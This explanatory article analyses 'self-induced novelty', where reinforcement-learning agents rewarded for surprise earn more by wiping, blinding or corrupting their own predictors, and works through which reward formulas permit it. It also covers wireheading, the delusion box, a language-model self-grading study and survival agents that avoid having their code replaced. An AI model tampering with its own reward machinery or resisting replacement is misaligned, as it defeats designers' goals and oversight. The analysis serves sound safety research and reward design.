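# Self-induced novelty: when an agent rewarded for surprise profits from a worse model of the world

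## How an agent could make familiar things new again

In self-induced novelty, an artificial agent earns reward by making its own knowledge worse. This can arise wherever designers reward an agent for observations it failed to predict. Such an agent can find something new or lose the ability to predict something familiar, and it may earn the same reward either way.

Suppose a robot in an office building with forty rooms earns a point for every room whose contents it fails to predict, and keeps a map of what it has seen. After visiting every room once, it has forty points and a complete map. From then on it earns nothing, because it can predict what is in every room. If one of its commands deletes the map, the robot can delete it, walk round again and collect another forty points. The building has not changed, so the second tour teaches the robot only what it knew before the deletion. If training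 favours only points, and deleting the map loses the robot less than forty of them, then repeatedly mapping and deleting earns more than sitting still with a complete map.

### Why designers reward novelty at all

The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, training shifts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, towards whatever brings the largest total reward. The designer specifies the reward and leaves the behaviour to training. This works well when reward comes often, as with the running score of a video game, but when reward is rare the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

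In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms and gave them a single point for reaching the goal, which was in the room furthest from the start. Agents with only that reward never found the goal. When the researchers added a bonus for observations that the agent predicted badly, the agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

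A bonus like this is a novelty reward, which is a reward for observations that are new or unexpected by some measure. Most versions depend on a world model, or predictor, the part of an agent that predicts what it will observe next. *World Discovery Models* (2019), following a scheme of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, adds three parts: a learning algorithm that improves the model, a generator that computes reward from it, and a reinforcement learner that chooses actions to collect the reward. Agents often use the world model to plan as well, and Bhaskara and Wang (2026) point out in *Curiosity-Critic* that the model's errors then compound from one step of a plan to the next.

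The simplest novelty reward needs no predictor. The agent counts its visits to each place and gets a smaller bonus there as the count grows. Prediction-error rewards, which Schmidhuber described in 1990, depend on the gap between what the model predicts and what the agent observes. A common measure of that gap is surprise, which is larger when the predictor gave the observation a lower probability. In 1991 he proposed rewarding learning progress instead, meaning a predictor's improvement on a given body of data. Schmidhuber illustrates the difference with two examples in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). An agent in a dark room soon predicts everything it sees, while an agent in front of a screen of white noise never does. A prediction-error reward continues indefinitely for the noise, but learning progress stops in both places. A version from 1995 rewards information gain, meaning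 how far an observation shifts the agent's probabilities over hypotheses about the world.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a novelty reward should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, since a bonus that persists can bias the trained policy away from the task. So designers want the robot to eventually earn no novelty reward from the building, and they assume that the reward will then stay at zero. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes that the novelty reward for a given place never rises over time. A visit counter that nobody tampers with satisfies this assumption, but a trained predictor does so only as long as its predictions for that place do not get worse.

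### Four routes to a worse model

Self-induced novelty is novelty reward that an agent gets by making its predictor, memory or inputs worse, rather than by finding anything new in the world. It can do this through forgetting, blinding, corruption or resetting.

An agent can also forget without deleting its map. Most predictors are neural networks, which can lose what they learned earlier when they train on different data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Hwang and colleagues found it in the Atari game James Bond, where the novelty reward for the opening screen kept rising during training even though the screen is the same in every episode. They attributed this to the growing number of updates that the network made on other scenes before it saw the opening again. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) notes that the predictor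 mostly learns about recently visited states, so the agent may treat an old one as novel. An agent able to exploit this would only have to choose where it spends its time. The robot could patrol the east wing for a month, until its network no longer predicts the west wing, and then return there.

Blinding degrades the agent's sensors but leaves its memory intact, so the agent can predict less. Covering the camera completely would earn no reward, because the robot would correctly predict black. Schmidhuber's dark room is dull for the same reason. The robot gets more reward if it loses the cue it predicts from but can still see what it is trying to predict. Suppose it knows which room comes next from the number on the door. If it disables the sensor that reads door numbers, its map stays accurate, but it no longer knows which part of the map applies and has to guess which of forty rooms comes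 next. Burda and colleagues point out more generally that partial observability, where an agent sees only some of what matters, can keep prediction errors high even in a world with no randomness.

An agent can also corrupt its predictor. If it can edit its own parameters, it could add random numbers to them. If it controls its own learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), it could set the rate so high that every update spoils the one before. Burda and colleagues list a poor learning algorithm and an overly simple model among the causes of lasting prediction error. They had a designer's mistakes in mind, but an agent that could introduce the same flaws deliberately would earn the same reward.

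Resetting restores an untrained state, as when the robot reloads the software it was delivered with. Some designs already contain a partial reset. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) computes novelty partly from a memory of surprises within the current episode, and its program empties that memory when the episode ends. A second network keeps its record across episodes, so emptying the memory should not restore the whole reward. Still, an agent that can end an episode at will can trigger this partial reset. Burda and colleagues saw the opposite incentive in agents whose predictor carried over from one game to the next. Those agents avoided dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

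### Static on a screen, and false observations

The best-known failure of novelty rewards leaves the agent undamaged. A television that shows random images is impossible to predict, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can do well by watching it and learning nothing. Burda and colleagues tested this noisy-television problem by adding a television to their maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though with long enough training some agents still reached the goal consistently. One earlier defence had computed prediction errors only over things the agent could affect, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this does not exclude a television whose channel the agent can change.

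Even a perfect model could not predict the next image on the television, and watching it leaves the robot's map of the building as good as it was. After a deletion, the robot itself is the source of the unpredictability, because it could predict every room an hour earlier and will be able to again after one more tour.

Filtering out noise does not, on its own, stop an agent from gaining reward by deleting what it has learned. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding improvement in the model instead of prediction error. Bhaskara and Wang keep the error but subtract an estimate of the part that no amount of training would remove. Both methods draw agents away from television static and towards things that they predict badly but could learn to predict well. A building that the robot has just erased from memory fits that description, so the robot can still earn reward by learning it again.

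A different failure occurs when an agent rewrites its own inputs. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a grid world with a tile that lets an agent modify its own sensors. Every later observation then carries the largest reward the program allows, roughly ten thousand trillion. The delusion box, which Ring and Orseau imagined in 2011, is a more general device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Such an agent can leave its predictor and memory intact and feed them false data. This is close to blinding, but a robot that rewrites its inputs receives content it has chosen, rather than less information about the real building.

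### In what sense this is wireheading

An agent wireheads when it raises its reward signal by interfering with the process that produces it, without doing what the designers meant to reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the word to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* exists because people apply the term to several subtly different things. For Africa and Ting, reward hacking means exploiting a measure that captures the designer's goal poorly, and wireheading is the special case in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself. By this useful distinction, watching the television is reward hacking, as *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls it, but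 not wireheading. Self-induced novelty is wireheading, because the agent tampers with whatever computes its novelty reward.

Self-induced novelty is an odd case because the scorer is often also the agent's knowledge. Africa and Ting trained language models to summarise news articles. When each model's own grade for its summary served as the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside measure as the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. A model can give itself a higher grade without damaging anything it knows about summaries. The robot, by contrast, judges novelty with the same map that it uses to get around. Deleting from the map earns it more reward but makes it worse at navigating, so it can no longer find the charging station.

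Losing part of its map might not deter the agent. If novelty is its only source of reward, the map is useful only for collecting that reward, and forgetting where a charging station is matters only because a flat battery would stop the agent from earning more. The agent may also be able to avoid losing any useful knowledge. Random network distillation, the method in Hwang and colleagues' James Bond runs, trains a separate network to imitate a fixed random one and uses the error as the bonus. An agent that damaged the imitating network would keep all the knowledge it acts on.

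### Three claims that need separate evidence

Evidence that an agent forgets is not evidence that forgetting would increase its reward. Even if forgetting would increase its reward, that is not evidence that the agent forgets for that purpose.

Hwang and colleagues measured forgetting by letting an agent wander at random over a ten-by-ten grid without returning to its starting square. The predictor's error for that square went up. The agent was not pursuing reward, so the forgetting was not a strategy to gain it.

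Whether an agent can earn more reward by forgetting depends on the reward formula and the available actions, and can often be worked out on paper. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analyse a different fault this way in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*. They describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At start-up, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off from then on, or it can skip the inspection and keep a random display running. They prove that when later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the policies with the highest total surprise are exactly those that skip the inspection. This shows which policies the reward favours, but they explicitly make no claim about how a learning agent would perform in training.

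The hardest claim to establish is that an agent forgets in order to raise its reward. *CURIOUS* (2018) describes an agent that learns several reaching and cube-moving tasks and uses learning progress to decide which to practise. In one run, the agent lost a skill it had already mastered, the learning-progress score for that task rose, and the agent went back to practising it. But the paper attributes the loss to training on the other tasks, and the extra practice helped the agent recover the skill. The run therefore doesn't show an agent forgetting in order to raise its score.

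Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what a reward favours. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents in a key-and-door puzzle three artificial needs, rewarded them for relieving those needs as well as for solving the puzzle, and added an easy action that reset all the needs at once. This is only an analogy, because the action resets needs and not a world model. With the action available, 2 of 80 training runs solved the puzzle, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The reward still favoured solving the puzzle. An attempt that fails to solve it can never earn more than 0.75, and on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some solution earned more than that. The best solutions in the check used the reset once or twice before reaching the goal. The trained agents did not find these solutions, and their choices of action stayed close to random.

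## Working out whether a reward formula pays for a worse model

A designer can check on paper, before training anything, whether a novelty reward favours forgetting. The designer chooses something the predictor can learn completely, then adds up the reward for learning it, wiping the predictor and learning it again. The second total is the reward for the same number of steps without the wipe. If the first total is larger, the formula rewards making the model worse. The first total must include any reward or penalty at the moment of the wipe, and any other loss the wipe causes the agent, such as the steps it uses up. The same comparison can check for blinding or corruption, with that action in place of the wipe.

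### A room that always shows the same symbol

Suppose an agent watches a screen that could show either A or B at each step but always shows A. Its predictor starts by giving A and B equal probability. After n sightings of A, it gives A a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and approaches 1. The example and all the arithmetic on it are original to this reference.

If the reward is surprise, the agent earns 1 bit for the first A, 0.585 for the second and 0.415 for the third. These are the base-2 logarithms of 2/1, 3/2 and 4/3. Adding logarithms multiplies the fractions, and everything cancels except the last numerator, so the total after T sightings is log₂(T + 1). That comes to 6.66 bits for 100 steps, about half of which the agent earns in the first nine.

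Suppose the agent can also wipe the predictor, which takes one step, during which it sees nothing. One look followed by a wipe earns 1 bit every two steps, or 0.5 bits a step. Two looks and a wipe earn 1.585 bits every three steps, or 0.528 a step. With three looks the rate is back to 0.5, and it keeps falling after that. So the best plan is to repeat two looks and a wipe. In 100 steps the agent fits in 33 of these rounds and one last look, and earns 53.3 bits, eight times what it would get by only watching the screen. It finishes with a predictor that gives A a probability of 2/3, compared with 101/102 if it had never wiped.

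Making the wipe slower is a weak defence. Even a wipe that took 81 of the 100 steps would increase the agent's total reward, because nine looks before it and ten after it earn 6.78 bits. A fixed penalty for wiping also fails over a long enough run, because the agent can wait longer between wipes until each stretch of looking earns more than the penalty, while the reward per step for an agent that never wipes shrinks towards zero. The penalty might deter an agent that heavily discounts later rewards, but this depends on the discount rate, which a designer may want to change for other reasons.

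### Visit counts and changes of belief

A common count bonus equals 1/√n on the nth visit to a place, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. Clearing the counter restores the bonus to 1, so the counter is the part to protect.

Rewarding information gain can lead an agent to erase what it has learned, even though it sounds like a reward for knowledge. In the room, the hypotheses are all the possible rates at which the screen shows A, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely. The usual measure of gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's new and old probabilities, in bits. The first A gives a gain of 0.279 bits, the second 0.104 and the third 0.054. A wipe resets the probabilities, so the next A gives 0.279 bits again. The agent therefore gets the most reward by alternating looks and wipes almost throughout.

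| Reward | 100 steps without a wipe | 100 steps with the best schedule of wipes |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 6.66 bits | 53.3 bits |
| Count bonus, 1/√n | 18.6 | 57.7 |
| Information gain | 0.60 bits | 14.0 bits |

The figures for information gain assume that the wipe itself earns nothing. They would be worse for a program that compares the agent's beliefs at successive steps without checking what changed them. Because the divergence is never negative, the agent would earn 0.443 bits for a wipe after one look, more than it earned for the look.

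*Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) proves that the information gain an agent expects over a whole stretch of experience equals the gain over the first part plus the gain it expects over the rest. The proof assumes that taking an action, before any observation comes back, leaves the agent's knowledge unchanged. A wipe does change it, so the result doesn't rule out an agent profiting from one.

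Even without wipes, one-step gains can add up to much more than the agent has learned overall. Sun and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from a distribution with three outcomes and tracked both quantities. The sum of the one-step gains rose steadily, while the gain measured from the agent's initial beliefs went up and down because some samples moved the agent back towards those beliefs.

One repair is to reward only changes in the distance from the initial beliefs. A wipe then cancels exactly the reward the agent had gained. But this distance doesn't measure accuracy. An agent able to edit its beliefs could make itself certain that the screen always shows B, and the formula would reward it for the large change. To avoid that, the formula has to score the predictor against observations the agent has actually made.

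### Testing both predictors on the same history

Schmidhuber's version of learning progress does this. He treats the predictor as a compressor, since data that a model predicts well take fewer bits to store, and he rewards the agent for the bits it saves. Looks, in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), writes the reward between times t and t + 1 as

C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)).

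Here h(≤t+1) is everything the agent has observed so far, p(t) is its compressor at time t, and C is the number of bits needed to encode that history with that compressor. Both terms use the same history, so the old and new models are evaluated on the same data. *Driven by Compression Progress* explicitly requires this, and Schmidhuber (2010) repeats the requirement in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*.

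An untrained predictor needs 1 bit for each A in a stored history of ten As, or 10 bits in all. After training on two of them, it needs 0.415 bits for each, or 4.15 in all, so the agent earns a reward of 5.85 bits. If the agent then wipes the predictor, the total goes back up to 10 bits and the reward is −5.85. Training on the same two As again earns 5.85. However often the agent repeats this cycle, the rewards for each wipe and the relearning after it add up to zero.

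This works only if each measurement starts from the score where the previous one ended. Schmidhuber describes a loop that tests the current compressor on the history, runs a learning algorithm, tests the result on the same history and gives the agent the difference in scores as its reward. The loop then starts again with a fresh test. If the agent damages its compressor between passes, the fresh test uses the damaged compressor as the baseline, so the agent loses no reward for the damage and earns some for repairing it. A designer can prevent this by carrying the last score forward instead of measuring again.

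Schmidhuber also warns that the loop can put long delays between an action and its reward, which makes it harder for the learner to work out which action led to the reward. Likewise, even if the formula fully penalizes a wipe, a trained agent may not connect the wipe to a penalty that arrives hundreds of steps later.

### Clipped losses, absolute values and missing history

Small changes to the formula remove the protection. If the program replaces negative rewards with zero, the agent is no longer penalized for wiping the ten As and earns 5.85 bits each cycle. If the program takes the absolute value, the agent earns 5.85 bits for forgetting and another 5.85 for relearning, a total of 11.7 bits per cycle.

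Designers have ordinary reasons for both. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) clips a related reward, which depends on how well a second network can recognise what the agent was trying to do. A perfect recogniser should rarely do worse than a guess made without looking, so the paper treats negative values as errors of an undertrained network and sets them to zero. This improved the agents' performance. That reward doesn't compare a model with its earlier self, so clipping it doesn't create the cycle described here. But someone who sees learning progress dip below zero during training could easily apply the same reasoning, take the dips for noise and clip them too.

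Published systems often use absolute values to counter forgetting. SAGG-RIAC, a method for robots that set their own practice goals, divides the possible goals into regions and prefers those where competence is changing fast. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013) explains that the absolute value counts falling competence as well as rising competence, so the robot returns to regions where its competence has dropped and restores it. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the same measure to an agent that practises reaching for targets at several levels of precision. Every 1,000 steps, it tests the agent on ten random targets at each level and compares recent scores with earlier ones. A fall from hitting every target to hitting none gets the same priority as the reverse, which, according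 to the paper, avoids catastrophic forgetting.

The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists nine works, including *CURIOUS*, that use absolute learning progress to choose what an agent practices. One variant it describes multiplies absolute progress by the agent's failure rate. This product rises when an agent loses a skill it had mastered, because both factors increase.

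Most of these systems use the measure to choose what to practise next, not to train the agent's individual movements. The choice is usually made by a bandit algorithm, a simple learner that picks repeatedly among a few options based on the reward each has produced. The bandit can't erase a skill directly, but it can neglect one until the network loses it, and collect reward both as the skill declines and as it recovers. None of these works reports a bandit that learned to do this. The absolute value seems a sensible way to notice lost skills, but it becomes a hazard when the system that receives the reward can also cause the loss.

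*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019), a survey with experiments, distinguishes learning progress from "amount of learning" and notes that taking the absolute value of the first gives the second. It warns that this needs care, since designers probably don't want to reward predictions for getting worse. It also lists weight change, a measure that rewards an agent according to how much its predictor's parameters change. Wiping the predictor changes them a lot, so this formula would reward the wipe directly. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes a similar reward based on unsigned temporal-difference errors, which are the gaps between how well the agent expected to do and its revised estimate a step later. Because the errors are unsigned, the agent gets as much reward for a disappointment as for a pleasant surprise of the same size.

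Schmidhuber built one system of each sort in 1991. In the first, a separate network estimated how reliable the predictor was, and the reward was positive when that estimate rose and negative when it fell. In the second, a network learned to forecast how training would change the predictor's output, and the reward was the absolute value of the forecast. The reward would therefore have been the same for an accurate forecast that the predictor would get much worse as for an accurate forecast of an equally large improvement.

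The protection also disappears if the wipe erases the stored history. The formula then has no data on which to test the damaged predictor, so it applies no penalty. When the next A arrives, training shortens the encoding of a one-item history from 1 bit to 0.585. The A after that makes a two-item history, and training shortens its encoding from 1.17 bits to 0.83. The agent gains 0.755 bits of reward in total, and it can repeat this in every cycle. *Driven by Compression Progress* lists storing everything as its first principle, on the grounds that the data are the only basis for whatever the agent can know. Here, storing everything is also a security requirement, because it keeps the agent from gaining reward by wiping its predictor and history together.

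Few systems meet this condition. The computation needed to test a compressor on the whole history grows in proportion to the history, and Schmidhuber says that his own systems from 1990 to 2002 used only parts of it. A partial test penalizes forgetting only in the part it covers. Suppose the robot with forty rooms on its map gains a point when it becomes able to predict a room and loses one when it stops being able to. If the program checks only the room where the robot is standing, the robot loses one point by deleting the map and gains forty on its next tour.

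The reward in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* has a milder form of this limitation. It compares the predictor's present error with a second network's estimate of the previous version's error. If a wipe spares the second network, the present error should exceed the estimate, which should lower the agent's reward. But this happens only at places the agent visits before the second network adjusts. If the wipe resets both networks, no estimate of the earlier error remains, so the reward can't reflect the loss.

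### Observations that arrive while the predictor is ignorant

Schmidhuber's formula can still reward ignorance even when the program keeps the whole history, tests all of it and counts every loss in full. The rewards in the ten-A cycle summed to zero because the history stayed the same. In practice the history grows, and each new observation adds the number of bits that the current predictor needs to encode it. Over a run that starts with no history, the total reward is the sum of the bits needed to encode each observation when it arrived, minus the bits needed to encode the whole history at the end. An agent can therefore raise its total reward by predicting observations poorly when they arrive and well by the end of the run.

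In the one-symbol room, an agent that trains after every look earns 5.24 bits in 100 steps. If it instead delays all training until it has seen 100 As, each A enters the history at 1 bit, and training at the end reduces the total from 100 bits to 1.42. The agent then earns 98.6 bits and ends with the same predictor. It can also exploit this gap by wiping. Suppose it repeats two looks and a wipe 30 times, then looks for the last ten steps, each time training only on what it has seen since the last wipe. It still earns 42.2 bits, even though the formula deducts reward for all 30 wipes.

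Bhaskara and Wang start from a reward of the same form, the change in prediction error summed over every learnable transition so far, so it would have the same gap. The reward they actually use is the noise-corrected error, which doesn't re-test old transitions.

Two changes to the formula would help. The program could retrain a damaged predictor on the stored history before admitting anything new, so that the agent never makes new observations with a damaged predictor. Or it could score both predictors on a fixed set of observations that doesn't grow during the run. If that set contains ten As, the agent can earn at most 10 bits in total, whatever it does and in whatever order. But the reward can then run out, and it doesn't count anything outside the set.

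### Progress made to order

An agent can also leave its predictor alone and arrange to receive observations that are hard to compress at first. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber proposed gains in the compression of sensory data as a goal for AI, and argued that this goal would lead to science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected from the audience. He suggested, according to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, that such an AI would build devices that encrypt long runs of 1s and 0s with a secret key and then reveal the key. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a transcript of a later talk, he explains that a long stream that looked random then suddenly compresses to a single run of 1s.

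A thousand encrypted 1s take about a thousand bits to encode when they arrive. Once the agent has the 128-bit key, they take little more than the length of the key, so the agent earns over 800 bits of reward. It can then build another device with a new key. Its model stays intact and its history complete, and it learns something each time, though only about a puzzle it set for itself. So this isn't self-induced novelty, and the same-history condition doesn't prevent it. Arbital presents the case as the designer's failure of imagination. Schmidhuber found that science and art ranked highest among the activities he had thought of, but the AI would search a larger set.

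Looks credits Steve Rayhawk with a similar argument. A program generates a long pseudorandom sequence from a shorter seed. The agent stores the sequence at full length, then looks up the seed and replaces the sequence with the seed and the generator's code. Lengthening the seed and sequence can make the gain arbitrarily large.

Looks then works out that the trick's success depends on how C counts computing time. If C measures only the length of the compressed program, the agent gains nothing by learning the seed, because it could already have written a short program that tries every possible seed, however slowly. If C also includes a term logarithmic in running time, the gain is at most logarithmic in the length of the seed. But Schmidhuber meant his principle for agents with limited computing power, which can't try every seed, and for them the trick works. Looks proposes weighting progress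 by the importance of the data, with zero for such sequences and more for books or faces. That would remove the reward for worthless puzzles, but an agent could still gain by forgetting a book and reading it again, because the book carries a high weight each time.

His other caveat is that humans discount future rewards hyperbolically, so their preferences can reverse as a reward comes closer, and they may choose quick satisfaction over a larger total reward. He concludes that people will prefer experiences that limit how fast they can consume the progress. This is more relevant to Schmidhuber's account of art than to whether a formula rewards forgetting.

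Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue in *Position* that existing measures of interestingness, which rely on past progress, come too late, because a system learns how much progress an object offered only after making the effort. They propose treating interestingness as a forecast of future compression progress. In a longer technical version, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), they judge a new object together with the agent's compressed history, so the object counts as interesting if it helps compress what the agent already has. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and report the same pattern in experiments with three simple computing systems.

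The forecast is meant for choosing what to study, and it seems reasonable for that. Rewarding an agent for having a high forecast would be risky. In the ten-A history, a predictor trained on two As can save at most 4.15 more bits, but after a wipe it can save up to 10. Forgetting therefore increases the progress the agent can expect to make. A reward for the level of expected progress would favour staying ignorant, because the agent could collect it without relearning anything.

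### Signed changes over a fixed record

An agent cannot increase its total reward by making its model worse and then restoring it if each reward is the signed change in one quantity, measured over a record that the agent cannot alter. Suppose that Q is the predictor's score on that record and each reward is the new Q minus the old one. When the rewards are added, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final Q minus the initial Q, so any cycle that returns Q to its starting value earns nothing. Lowering Q temporarily doesn't help under discounting either, because the discounted total is a weighted average of the later values of Q, minus the initial value, and a temporary drop can only reduce that average.

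*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) uses the same cancellation for a different kind of reward. Its agents have four artificial needs that grow over time and that certain events relieve, and the reward is the drop in a weighted sum of the squared needs. The paper shows that an agent's total reward for an episode stays within fixed bounds whatever the agent does, with or without discounting. When all the weights are positive, the most an agent can receive is the sum's starting value.

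The example also shows the rule's limits. An action that sets all the needs to zero on the first step earns that maximum at once, though the agent has done nothing useful. Similarly, an agent rewarded for novelty could write a perfect score into Q without learning anything. A signed reward would reward that in full, but only once per sum. In these experiments every need starts each episode at half its maximum, and neither episode's total includes the jump from the end of one episode to the start of the next. A predictor that returns to its untrained state between episodes would therefore earn its whole learning reward again in each one, even if every loss within the episode were correctly subtracted.

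## What the delusion box argument shows about agents that seek knowledge

The cycle check tests one formula at a time. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) more broadly examines which goals would lead an ideal agent to falsify its own observations. It compares four agents with different goals, each able to do this, and finds that only the agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for false observations. The argument doesn't extend to damage to an agent's own memory or predictor, so it doesn't show that a designer could avoid self-induced novelty by choosing the right goal.

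### The box and the four agents

Ring and Orseau model the world as a computer program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations. The agent doesn't know which program this is, so it assigns a prior probability to every possible program and rules out those whose output doesn't match what it observes. Ring and Orseau base all four agents on AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, so all four have unlimited computing power and plan perfectly. They differ only in their utility, which is the number each tries to maximise, and in how they weight future steps.

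The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. One part of each action acts on the world, and the other is a program, d, that the box runs on the world's real output, o. The agent receives d(o) instead of o. At first d returns its input unchanged, so the agent sees what is really there. The agent can replace d with any program, including one that ignores the world and always shows the same picture. The choice of d has no direct effect on the rest of the world.

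The reward seeker finds a reward between 0 and 1 in each observation and adds up these rewards over a fixed number of future steps. The goal seeker gets 1 only once, when its observations satisfy a fixed goal, and each step of delay halves that value. The prediction seeker gets 1 for every observation it predicts correctly.

The knowledge seeker's utility is minus the prior probability of its history. That probability is the combined weight of the programs the agent has not yet ruled out, so utility rises as the agent rules out more. The agent counts its utility only at a single moment, a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose each of the forty rooms in the robot's building either has a desk or doesn't, and the robot initially considers all 2⁴⁰ combinations equally likely. Its history has probability 1 before it looks anywhere, 1/2 after one room and 1/1,024 after ten. Its utility rises from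 −1 to −0.5 to about −0.001, and can never exceed zero.

### Why three of the agents use it

The reward seeker can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Whether it does depends on P, the probability it gives to having a box at all, and on r, the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most r if the box exists and 1 if it doesn't, which makes Pr + (1 − P). The first quantity is larger when

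P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects to average 0.5 by behaving honestly therefore uses the box once it is about 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects to average 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%. These thresholds are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing and that honest behaviour in a world with no box earns the maximum. A real agent would probably switch sooner. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough to become this confident.

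The goal seeker chooses the box at a much lower value of P. If three well-chosen observations would satisfy the goal, and reaching it without the box takes ten actions, the box is the better choice once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128. The delay penalty favors the shorter route enough to outweigh the low probability.

The argument about the prediction seeker depends on how many mistakes an agent makes before it has identified its world. If the world has prior probability p, an ideal predictor makes roughly log₂(1/p) errors, because each mistake rules out worlds that hold at least half of the remaining probability. A complicated world with a prior of 2⁻²⁰ therefore leads to about twenty errors. But if all the worlds that contain a delusion box have a combined prior of 2⁻⁴, the agent needs only about four errors to become convinced that it is in one of them. It then programs the box to output something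 predictable and never has to learn which one.

The reward seeker can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone, so it still sees its surroundings. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace the observations themselves, and Ring and Orseau describe them as blinding themselves to the real world. For the prediction seeker, the box has the same effect as Schmidhuber's dark room. A novelty reward is meant to prevent that outcome, which raises the question of whether seeking novelty instead of predictability is safe.

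### Why the knowledge seeker mostly leaves the box alone

Suppose the robot has visited ten rooms and then plays itself a film it has composed. The robot's own program determines what appears in the film, so the film is compatible with every arrangement of the other thirty rooms. The probability of the robot's history therefore stays at 1 in 1,024 however long the film runs. If the robot instead spends the same time visiting ten more rooms, the probability drops to about one in a million.

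Ring and Orseau argue that no program the agent sends to the box can lower the probability of its history below the combined prior of all the worlds that contain a box, because those worlds would all produce the same observations. The true world is only one of these and has a smaller prior, so the agent can lower the probability further by observing the world without the box's interference and ruling out the others. The box's output can at most confirm the simple hypothesis that there is a box and it is running the agent's program.

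Orseau gave a shorter version of the argument in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013). An agent can fake rewards, he said, but it cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. He added that this depends on what "knowledge" means. An agent whose goal was to be able to predict all its possible futures might jump into a trap where every action leads to the same observation, since it could then predict everything. The knowledge seeker gives such a trap no value, because its goal is to rule out hypotheses and it could not do that there.

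Ring and Orseau argue only that the knowledge-seeking agent will not use the delusion box consistently. The agent might well use the box once, since a single trial rules out every world that has no box. Their argument is for an informed version of the agent, which knows the true world when it chooses actions but still calculates its utility from the prior. They expect a learning version to behave similarly but do not prove it, and they call their results statements and arguments rather than theorems.

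The argument also depends on the assumption of unlimited computing power. An ideal agent can predict the output of any program it writes, but a real one can write a short program whose output it cannot predict, such as a good pseudorandom generator or the encryption device from Yudkowsky's objection to Schmidhuber. Its predictor would treat each bit of that output as a surprise, lowering its estimate of the history's probability. A real agent with a delusion box could therefore fake knowledge in a way that Ring and Orseau's agent cannot.

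### Damaging the program but keeping the history

The delusion box only changes what an agent receives, so it cannot delete the robot's map.

Ring and Orseau consider agents whose code can change. They build on a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), which introduced the Simpleton Gambit. In this thought experiment, as described in the LessWrong entry *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent can collect more reward than it could in any other way, but only if it rewrites itself so that it can take only one default action from then on. An agent that maximises utility accepts, and it ends up with very little if it was wrong about the offer. To tempt a knowledge seeker, the offer would have to consist of knowledge. If the default action happened to bring in more informative observations than the agent's own choices would, accepting would score higher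 under the formula, which measures the history and not the agent's intelligence.

The environment can only read the agent's code in the companion paper, but in the delusion-box paper it can also change that code. A reward seeker with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward at every step, and the only remaining danger is that something replaces its code. Ring and Orseau argue that in a simplified case it behaves exactly like a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original code is running and 0 otherwise. Survival agents can stop exploring: if the environment might delete the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, the agent may eventually decide never to take that action again, and so never find out whether the danger has passed.

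The knowledge seeker has no endless supply of utility to protect, so it goes on exploring, though Ring and Orseau expect it to be more timid than before. To show that it is not just a survival agent, they substitute a simpler surprise seeker, which gets 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. Staying intact doesn't guarantee a surprise. In the other direction, they remark that "the agent must be intelligent to be surprised". (Their two logical arrows seem to be the wrong way round, but the wording makes the intended meaning clear.)

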